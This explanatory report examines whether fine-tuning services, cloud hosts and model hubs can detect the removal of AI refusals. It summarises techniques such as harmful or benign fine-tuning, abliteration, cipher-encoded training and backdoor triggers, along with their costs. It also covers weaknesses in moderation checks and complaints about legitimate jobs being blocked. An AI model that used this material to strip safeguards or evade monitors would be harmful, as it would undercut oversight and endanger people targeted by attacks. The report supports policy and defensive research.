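# Can compute providers and model hubs police the removal of AI safeguards?

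## What safeguard removal is and which companies it passes through

Safeguard removal means changing an AI model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers train chatbots and coding assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for a bomb recipe or for code to break into a hospital's network. This behavior is encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so people who can change the weights can weaken or remove the refusals.

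Few of those people work entirely on their own equipment. They may download the model from one company's website, rent computers from a second and publish the result through a third. Counter-terrorism specialists have argued that these intermediaries should share developers' duty to prevent misuse. Whether they could do much depends on what they can see.

### Weights, refusals and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of weights and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares the weights to knobs and dials on a machine. A developer sets the weights by training the model, first on an enormous amount of text and then on examples of good answers, which include examples of when to decline. The trained model refuses most plainly harmful requests, but it also refuses some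 innocuous ones, which users complain about.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers and their customers can both do it, and most of it is mundane, such as getting a model to write in a firm's house style or sort its invoices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a new model as big as the original. A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the user loads together with the original model. An adapter can be a hundredth of the model's size or less. It does nothing without the original model, but a website may host the adapter alone.

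Closed and open-weight models differ in who holds the weights. A closed model runs on machines that its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and cut off customers. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall the files or monitor how people use their copies.

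Some safeguards therefore do not come with a model's weights. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, said it had trained its GLM-5.3 model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Only the training is in the weights. Screening and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model, and someone running it at home can leave them out.

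### How refusals weaken

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when the customer has no access to the weights. In the best-known demonstration, in 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises the work. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in both models, and it cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service.

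The altered models then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds the ten examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had taught the models little and had mostly removed their refusals, exposing what they could already do.

Two further experiments matter more for policing such training. In one, the researchers used 10 to 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful and that content moderation tools did not flag, and again got models that answered a broad range of harmful requests. In the other, they used popular, entirely benign datasets that machine learning researchers routinely train on, and the models still became less safe, though to a lesser extent. A customer can thus weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, so a weakened model is poor evidence of bad intent.

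The GPT-3.5 result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models and the versions that customers had fine-tuned. OpenAI is also winding down all self-serve fine-tuning. It has accepted no new organisations since May 2026, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The finding about open-weight models is still more relevant, because the old files remain available and newer models respond to safeguard removal in much the same way. Also in 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used adapters, one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to roughly one percent.

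People who hold the weights can also edit them directly. This requires no harmful examples and no training job, so an intermediary has no training data to inspect. Practitioners call the technique abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", and it grew out of academic research published in 2024. It used to take expertise, but NPR reported that by May 2026 free software had automated it, and that the process could take as little as a few minutes on a cheap laptop. That holds for small models; the largest ones need far more computing power.

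### What removal yields in 2026

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published the pilot of a benchmark that included two altered models. Its testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tried 26 of them on 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed), and graded nearly 2,500 written answers. They made one attempt per prompt, with no follow-up after a refusal, and varied the user's stated purpose. Every prompt was harmful, so complying counted as a failure.

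The two altered models, which third parties had made from open-weight originals and posted on mainstream model hubs, complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Models with their safeguards in place did not do especially well either. All the models together, including the altered two, refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they gave a warning and then supplied the content anyway. Compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the stated purpose.

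The sample is small, with two models and an average of about 90 answers from each. The percentages also measure how often the models comply, not how competent their answers are. Removing safeguards can measurably reduce a model's performance, and the outcome is less certain for the very largest models. An altered model that agrees to every request but gets the chemistry wrong is less dangerous than its compliance rate suggests. As of July, Tech Against Terrorism knew of no developer of a major open-weight model that had tried to remove that model's safeguards and published the results.

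In September, Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, tested ways to remove or bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had released about a month before. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, with the highest rate for the version whose weights Anthropic had edited. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) adds that there were 50 attempts per variant and that, on a separate measure, refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90 percent to between 2 and 12 percent. The edited model did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that trains and runs AI models) and cost about $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200.

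So the loss of performance that can follow removal did not appear here, at least on the one kind of question with a reported figure. The low refusal rate has some outside support. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a third party offering an altered GLM-5.3 that refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests, according to its maker's own tests.

Z.ai announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues nonetheless describe the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, since any refusals Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. This commercial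 interest is a reason to read the descriptions of the model with care, but it does little to weaken the measured results. The attacks failed against Claude, but that difference partly reflects access, since outsiders do not have Claude's weights and so cannot edit them.

How much an altered model can do depends on the original. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete, working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability, managed 56. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which counts differently, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first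 nine months of 2025. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model today therefore gets roughly what the best models could do several months ago, without the refusals.

Actual harm is harder to document. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. His point is a fair response to the alarm, but a month is a short time, and attacks prepared on a private copy leave no record with the developer.

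### Lawful reasons to want a model without refusals

Security work often looks like an attack, so a model that refuses anything resembling an attack is not much use for it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that people use models without safeguards for cybersecurity research and to catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre in Nebraska, mentioned police who might simulate terrorist attacks. Z.ai listed bug fixing, teaching cybersecurity and authorised security testing as legitimate uses for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders too.

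Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, also objects on principle. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. Whether or not he is right, a penetration tester and an extortionist may upload the same file, and an intermediary cannot tell from the file which of them sent it.

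### The path of one altered model

GLM-5.3 is a convenient example because it is too big for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware. Somebody who wants to alter it starts by downloading its weights, which fill 141 files, from a model hub, where this looks like any other download of a popular model.

The person then rents GPUs from a cloud host, unless they own a rack of them. The job would occupy 64 chips for about a day and a half at Anthropic's figure of 2,200 GPU hours, or for less than ten hours at the estimate for an experienced team. An order of that size is not unusual. The person can edit the weights directly on the rented machines, without a fine-tuning service. To train the model instead, they can use the same machines or give a dataset to a fine-tuning service that works with open-weight models.

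Whoever altered the model may then upload the weights, or an adapter, to a hub, but will skip this step if they want the model only for themselves. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, alongside thousands of other altered models. People who download an altered model also need powerful hardware to run it. They may rent that hardware from a GPU host or use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells the answers. Any harm happens at this last stage, when the hub can't see how the model is used.

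How each company's service works largely determines what it could observe during the process. The table lists what each company could technically observe, which is usually more than it looks at.

| | Fine-tuning service | Notebook service or GPU host | Model hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | All of it, since the customer uploads the examples | Only if it inspects the customer's files | Only what the uploader chooses to publish |
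| **Code** | Its own training code; the customer picks settings | A notebook service stores and runs the code; the host of a rented machine normally does not read it | Only code that comes with the model |
| **Weights** | Before and after training | On its machines, but it has to go looking | The complete files, or the adapter |
| **Behaviour** | Can test the new model, and can monitor its use while it runs on the service | Chip load, running time and traffic; normally not the model's answers | The uploader's description; answers only if the hub runs the model |
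| **Identity** | Account and payment details | Account, plus payment details if the service is not free | The uploader's account; downloaders only where it requires a log-in |
| **Can stop** | The job, the release of the new model, the account | The session or rental, the account | The listing, further downloads, the account |

Hubs can find out more about who their users are. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on the largest hub, makes visitors log in and review conditions, and someone then considers each request by hand before granting access. This process only controls future downloads, so it has no effect on copies people already have.

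A small model can pass through fewer companies. One person with a laptop can download it, remove its safeguards and use it at home. The hub is the only company with any record of this, and it recorded only an ordinary download of an unaltered model.

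## The checks that fine-tuning services run

A fine-tuning service is better placed than other intermediaries to notice safeguard removal, because it receives the training data, runs the training and holds the finished model. Services vary a lot in how they use this access. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both fine-tune OpenAI's closed models for customers, check a job at several stages and keep the finished model on their own machines. Some services that fine-tune open-weight models commit to much less checking and let the customer download the model.

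### From the account to the data check

Users need an account to start a fine-tuning job. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, requires a subscription and a user role that permits fine-tuning. With an account on file, the company can warn or suspend the user, though it may know little about who that is.

The customer then uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. Azure requires at least ten examples, and so does OpenAI, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft adds that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses and recommends hundreds or thousands. That advice is reasonable for teaching a skill, but ten examples were enough to weaken refusals in the 2023 experiments, so a service can't assume that a small file is harmless.

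Azure confirms that the training file has the right format, then screens its contents. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when the service offered GPT-4o and GPT-4, lists four kinds of harmful content that the check looks for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if Microsoft has allowed them to adjust the content filters on the models they run.

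The four categories come from ordinary content moderation, which mostly deals with text that is offensive or distressing to read. Text that helps someone commit a crime need not be either. Some of it would count as violence, but none of the four categories covers hacking or fraud.

OpenAI also screens training files, although its guide describes only the tests that come after training. The evidence for this screening is an error message, posted by many customers, that a file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create model outputs that would violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some, but customers who asked on its forum what the limit was did not get a figure.

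### Tests of the tuned model

Screening the data can't be enough, because training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Both companies therefore test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

OpenAI assesses each tuned model in 13 categories. Eight are familiar from content moderation: violence, hate, hate with threats, threatening harassment, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, encouragement or instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm. A ninth, "illicit", covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting. The other four are broad and depend on OpenAI's own policies: advice that violates those policies, propaganda (praise or assistance for a prohibited ideology), and two grades of sensitive data.

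Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment, even if it does well in the other twelve. OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short and suggests using the results, which are in the job's record, to decide what to fix before retraining. The guide does not give the thresholds or the number of test prompts, so an outsider cannot tell how far a model's refusals can weaken before it fails.

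A log that one customer posted in May 2026, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows when OpenAI tested a fine-tuned model. OpenAI accepted the file and started the job within about two seconds. The new model existed about 45 minutes later, and the evaluation began immediately. The evaluation's name, "refusals_v3", suggests that it measures whether the tuned model still refuses what it should. The altered model therefore exists before anyone has tested it, and OpenAI can withhold it only because the weights have never left its machines.

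Azure's second check works in a similar way. Once training ends, Microsoft's system simulates a conversation with the tuned model, as it does with the original models, and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories as before. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, Microsoft tells the customer which categories were at fault, blocks deployment and does not charge for the training. If a customer pauses training, Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after this check.

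Microsoft runs the evaluations in a separate private workspace for each customer and does not store training data in connection with them. According to its data privacy page, last revised in October 2025, the service logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". But the uploaded file stays in the customer's own Azure storage until the customer deletes it.

Businesses that train on confidential records have good reason to want this, but it limits what Microsoft could learn afterwards. If a tuned model turned out to have helped with an attack, the log would show that the model had passed the test, but not by how much or what it had answered.

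### Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes the checks runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can keep monitoring it. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both fine-tuned and original models. A separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, automated tools, including language models, do this review. Microsoft employees may then look at the flagged material.

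Some customers can opt out of part of this monitoring with Microsoft's approval, so their tuned models can get less scrutiny than usual. Microsoft then stops storing their prompts and answers for abuse monitoring and ends human review. Automated review may continue, and customers whose use shows severe or repeated abuse may lose access or have to accept human review again.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, relies more heavily on automation. Its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) look for harmful content, and no human sees what users type or what the model answers. AWS makes a looser commitment for Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS "may use" automated detection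 and may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances.

Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of its closed Gemini models for tasks such as classification and summarising. Its main published protection is a set of filters around the model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that blocks harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards in the model's weights, but it cannot retrain the filters because they run outside the model. However, customers can adjust some of the filters' thresholds, so how much is blocked depends partly on the customer whose model is being checked.

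All these arrangements depend on the provider keeping the weights. Microsoft's wider catalogue includes open-weight models, and the company says customers who tune a model from it for pay-per-use hosting cannot download the result either. But Microsoft evaluates only the models it sells directly. It tells customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations of the others, which include open models from Hugging Face.

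### Complaints about blocked jobs

Developers have complained on OpenAI's and Microsoft's public forums since at least 2024 that the checks block harmless work. Other readers cannot inspect the developers' data to check these claims.

In a long thread, *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic described trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, using examples that contained crude language and political argument. OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5 but now rejected the file without identifying which lines were at fault. Its support team advised removing problematic examples and checking the data with the company's public moderation tool. The researcher objected that dropping examples would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones, then tried a public benchmark of political tweets, which was also blocked. Another participant had the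 same problem with election campaign emails.

Several customers had data rejected even though they had already checked it with OpenAI's moderation tool. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* (August 2025) reports that the tool flagged hardly anything in a file that OpenAI then refused. *Fine-tuning blocked* (October 2025) describes a similar experience and adds that GPT-3.5 still accepted the same data. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes data on Azure that Microsoft's check rejected for violence after OpenAI's tool had let it through.

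*RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes how Azure rejected some of the data that Ayala's organisation was using to train a classifier, because it was flagged for violence. The organisation already had approval to modify content filters, but that did not help with training. Ayala did not dispute the label but said that the flagged examples were essential. Someone building a filter for violent text has to train it on violent text, and a check that looks only at the content will treat that job much like a harmful one.

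Developers have also complained about the tests run after training. On OpenAI's forum, thomas11, in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, reported that a $500 job had failed for "harassment". The data concerned a specialised programming language and, according to thomas11, contained no negative words. The customer later learned that OpenAI had not charged for the failed job. Another developer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, repeated a job with data and settings that had previously passed, but the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. The same reply appeared in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where a customer asked for a record of what had changed and was told there was nothing more to share.

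Some jobs failed because the evaluation itself malfunctioned. The job in the May 2026 log stopped because the evaluation hit an internal error on all three attempts. A customer had described the same fault in February in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Neither case involved a judgement about the model, but the customer still did not get a working model.

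The reports are good evidence that OpenAI rejected files without saying which lines were at fault, and that files could pass its public tool but fail its private check. They also suggest that the tests sometimes changed or broke without a public explanation. Identifying the lines at fault would help honest customers, but also people trying to get harmful data accepted. This may be one reason OpenAI did not identify them, though nobody replying in these threads gives that reason.

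Customers' posted complaints are not enough to estimate a false positive rate. Customers whose jobs go through have no reason to post, and many whose jobs fail probably don't post either. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start jobs themselves, in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. A few dozen complaints could be consistent with either a very low error rate or a fairly high one.

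It is also uncertain how much of the blocked data was harmless. One participant in the 2024 thread ran 900 examples through the moderation tool and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. That looks like an error, but the tool's results are weak evidence that the remaining examples were harmless. On a measure OpenAI uses that reflects both missed and wrongly flagged text, where 1 is perfect, the tool scores 0.95 for sexual content, 0.75 for illicit advice and only 0.64 for threatening harassment.

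A test can correctly flag a model trained only on harmless data. If thomas11's description is accurate, the test may have been wrong, or training on a narrow technical subject may have weakened the model's refusals, as benign datasets did in the 2023 experiments, and the test may have detected the change. The customer would be blameless in both cases. The second is a false positive if one judges a job by its data, but not if one judges it by the model it produces. The user reports contain too little about the models to show which explanation is right.

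### When the customer takes the weights

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, trains open-weight models. Customers supply their own data, write their own training loop and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's answers during training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, along with any modifications they have made on the service.

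These terms give Thinking Machines "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review. Customers are responsible for their data, may not use the service for anything unlawful or harmful, and must follow each third-party model's terms. The company can suspend accounts that break these rules. The terms do not describe a data check that every job must pass or a test of the tuned model before download. Thinking Machines may run such checks anyway, but the terms do not oblige it to.

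Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary access to a model and full release. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider "can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access". The company accepts that this is riskier than letting people only send prompts, but considers it safer than publishing the weights. This argument works only while the model stays on the provider's machines. Once a Tinker customer has downloaded a tuned model, revoking the account prevents further training but does not affect the downloaded copy.

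The original models are public, so a customer whom Tinker turned away could download the same weights and train them on rented GPUs. Checking Tinker jobs could still stop someone who lacks the skill to do that, or catch someone careless, but it protects less than the same check on a closed model that is available nowhere else.

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab added rules for its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids people to circumvent, disable or remove a model's built-in safeguards in order to do something the policy prohibits, such as creating weapons or malicious code. The rule covers modified versions and applies to anyone who downloads the weights, whether or not they use Tinker. On its most natural reading, the rule forbids removing safeguards only for prohibited purposes, so a researcher who removes refusals to study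 the model does not break it.

Thinking Machines did much the same in its own testing. It fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open-weight models offer. It concluded that refusals are not a durable safeguard for a model with public weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety work on open models. A flat ban on removing safeguards could conflict with that work. But a rule based on purpose is hard to enforce during training, because any harmful use would come later.

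Together AI, which also trains and runs open-weight models, has similar terms, updated in May 2026. It "may monitor" customers' use to assess compliance, forbids material that encourages criminal conduct, and can suspend accounts for a breach or to prevent a credible risk of harm. Like Tinker's, its terms do not mention a safety test of tuned models. Customers can also choose zero data retention, under which Together keeps their data and the model's output only while it processes a request, so investigators responding to a later complaint would have little to examine. According to a guide on SkillsMP, a third-party site, Together's customers can download either the adapter or the full model.

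The training job is therefore the last dependable chance for these services to run checks. The provider may still see how the model is used if the customer runs it on the same platform, but a downloaded model is not subject to the filters and abuse monitoring that apply to OpenAI's and Microsoft's customers.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers can submit jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

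OpenAI's notice gives no reason, safety or otherwise. One customer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money, and another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power. Tessl, a company that sells tools for software developers, thinks newer models follow instructions well enough that fewer customers need fine-tuning. These explanations are all plausible but unconfirmed.

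The service had fallen behind OpenAI's best models. For supervised fine-tuning, the method described here, its guide lists only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, all from April 2025. Someone who got past every check would have had a model from that generation with weakened safeguards, while people could already alter newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 without asking OpenAI. The service was therefore a less important place to stop dangerous safeguard removal in 2026 than in 2023.

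From January, OpenAI's customers will have no self-serve way to weaken the refusals in one of its models, which no screening could guarantee. There will then be no new self-serve jobs to put through the data check and the 13-category test. Monitoring will still matter for the models customers have already trained. Some of those may run for a long time, since OpenAI's list of retirements gave no end date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

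Customers who still want fine-tuning can go elsewhere. Three weeks before OpenAI's first cut-off, Microsoft (2026) was still adding fine-tuning features for OpenAI models on Azure, which, like OpenAI, checks the training data and tests the finished model. Tinker and Together offer newer open-weight models and let customers download the fine-tuned model, but their terms don't commit them to either check.

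## How accurately harmful fine-tuning can be detected

OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides describe the checks on a fine-tuning job, but not how often those checks work. Most available figures come from researchers who trained some harmful models and some harmless ones, then counted how many of each a check flagged.

The detection rate is the share of harmful fine-tuning jobs that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. Most checks give each job a score, and the service sets the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

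A service also needs to know what share of its flags are correct. Researchers can't measure this in a laboratory, because it depends on what share of the service's real jobs are harmful. Even if a check does well on an even mix of harmful and harmless jobs, most of its flags can be wrong when harmful jobs are rare.

### Reading the training examples

The moderation tools that screen customers' files usually score each example separately. They can catch openly harmful text but do much worse when the examples look innocent.

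In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the data for eight harmful fine-tuning jobs through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. The two files with the most flags both included examples from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary prompts and answers. The tool flags 10.75 percent of HelpSteer, including a rambling passage about death. In one of the two files, 1 percent of the examples were harmful, and the tool flagged none of those. HelpSteer by itself was also one of the study's harmless jobs, so a service relying on this tool would have found it more suspicious than most of the harmful jobs.

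Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as the 2023 experiments showed. To address this, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each example by its risk to the model's safety. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks on single examples are limited in principle in how well they can prevent misuse, so better scoring can help only so much.

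### Testing the tuned model

The usual way to test a finished model's refusals is to send it a fixed list of harmful requests and have another model grade the answers. Egler and colleagues used a list of 330 prompts in 11 categories. An AI agent using only this test caught 19 percent of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Many of the harmful models looked fairly safe because they misbehaved only in circumstances that a general test doesn't reproduce.

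The score is also less stable than a pass or fail verdict implies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models on two popular, harmless datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. These runs, and some further ones on answers that one of the models had written itself, produced 150 checkpoints. They sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

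In the most extreme case, the same model after four passes through the same data fulfilled 73 percent of requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Both versions would fail any sensible test, but if a swing of that size happened near a service's threshold, whether the customer got a model would depend only on the seed.

Test results can also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words and that users can normally change. The tuned versions of Meta's Llama model fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while those of Mistral's model showed no clear difference. The results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one Llama model could have reached the opposite conclusion. Repeated tests of the same unchanged model also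 gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found similar variation in four open-weight models with no extra fine-tuning. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of requests. For one Llama model, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from repeated tests 92.5 percent of the time. Verdicts varied most for requests involving copyright and hardly at all for those about self-harm. An average over hundreds of requests is steadier than the verdict on any one, so this noise matters mostly for models close to the threshold.

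Random variation, such as a different seed, may explain why one OpenAI customer's job failed after an earlier run with the same data and settings had passed. Testing each model several times would make the verdict more reliable, and customers would gain less by resubmitting a rejected job and hoping it passes.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. The tuned versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, although the scores varied a lot. They took this as a sign that OpenAI adds protections during or after training, but could not tell which. Partway through, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The monitoring had almost certainly detected ten benchmark prompts about promoting political beliefs and misclassified the safety test as a campaign.

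Some tests compare the tuned model's answers with the original's instead of looking only for refusals. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) does this to look for biases planted through a model's training data. In three runs over 48 clean models, it raised four false alarms in 144 checks, or just under 3 percent. Three were for the same model, whose training had led it to use the word "record" in nearly all of its 90 answers. The method could not tell this from a planted bias without knowing what the customer had trained the model to do. Customers fine-tune a model to make it behave differently, so even harmless fine-tuning produces differences that such tests can flag.

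### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Fine-tuning changes these numbers, sometimes detectably before the model's answers look unusual. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves biases in the activations strong enough to reveal the subject. A fine-tuning service has both the original and the fine-tuned model, so it can look for these biases.

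*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to models trained to exchange harmful requests and answers in a cipher. Its benchmark, CIFR, includes seven harmful versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each using a different cipher, and a range of harmless versions. As a defence, the paper proposes a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the end of a prompt and estimates whether the prompt is harmful.

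The abstract gives the probe's accuracy as over 99 percent. This is true of the average across the seven ciphers, which is 99.4 percent, but not of every cipher. The probe scored 100 percent on the four ciphers used in its training, and 96.8, 99.3 and 99.5 percent on the three that were new to it. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost nothing, scoring between 0 and 0.2 percent. A leading general-purpose model, instructed to look for coded messages, scored 100 percent on five ciphers but only 81 and 46 percent on the other two.

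These figures are for single prompts sent to a tuned model, so they cannot be compared with the share of harmful jobs a service catches. The paper describes the false positive rates as "low to moderate", which could mean many interruptions on a busy service. The researchers also did not test the probe against people who know about it and adapt.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also monitor models in use, but their method needs no examples of harmful prompts. They subtract the original weights from the tuned ones to find the main directions in which training changed the model, then flag any prompt that causes unusual activity in those directions. They tested this on models with a backdoor, which drop their safeguards when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Across nine set-ups, the method caught 93 to 100 percent of triggered uses the first time they occurred, with false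 positives below 1 percent. For questions on topics that a model had been trained to forget, detection ranged from 36 to 95 percent. A general loss of refusals may not give the method anything as specific to find as a backdoor does.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports the strongest results for a service that wants to check a whole model before releasing it. The method runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the tuned model, filters stylistic differences out of the activations, and measures the differences that remain. Parekh reports that it separated harmful from harmless models almost perfectly, even when only 1 percent of the training data was harmful. Tests based on the models' answers found nothing until the share reached 7.5 percent.

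The main experiments used a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and one type of harmful data, bad medical advice. According to the abstract, all four models in the study had perfect results with 1 percent harmful data. But a later section reports that only three of them reached 0.95 or better with 5 percent harmful data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Parekh puts the false positive rate below 2.5 percent "by construction", meaning that it follows from where the threshold sits relative to the scores of clean models. A count of how many harmless jobs from real customers were flagged would be better evidence.

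### Having an AI agent investigate the whole job

Each check described so far uses part of what a service can inspect. Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent nearly all of it: the training data, the original model and the tuned model. One of the three researchers, John Schulman, works at Thinking Machines Lab, which makes Tinker.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to act as a safety auditor. It could read training examples one at a time, request a summary of the whole file, or ask both models the same question and compare their answers. It could also write short programs and run the 330-prompt test, either in its standard form or adapted to what it suspected. It chose which tools to use and when to stop.

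The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and set out its evidence. Under its instructions, scores of 9 and 10 were only for severe, systematic safety failures, and scores of 0 to 2 were for models that behaved appropriately throughout. The agent had to consider whether the tuned model refused harmful requests and, if it did not, whether its answers were specific and convincing enough to do damage. It was supposed to give less weight to incoherent answers to dangerous questions.

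The eight harmful jobs came from published research. Some hid harmful material in a cipher or among harmless examples, some trained the model to misbehave only in certain situations, and others used data with no obvious connection to the behaviour it produced. All eight had run on OpenAI's own service and passed its existing checks. The detection rates therefore apply to difficult cases, and a service that also receives crude attempts should catch a larger share.

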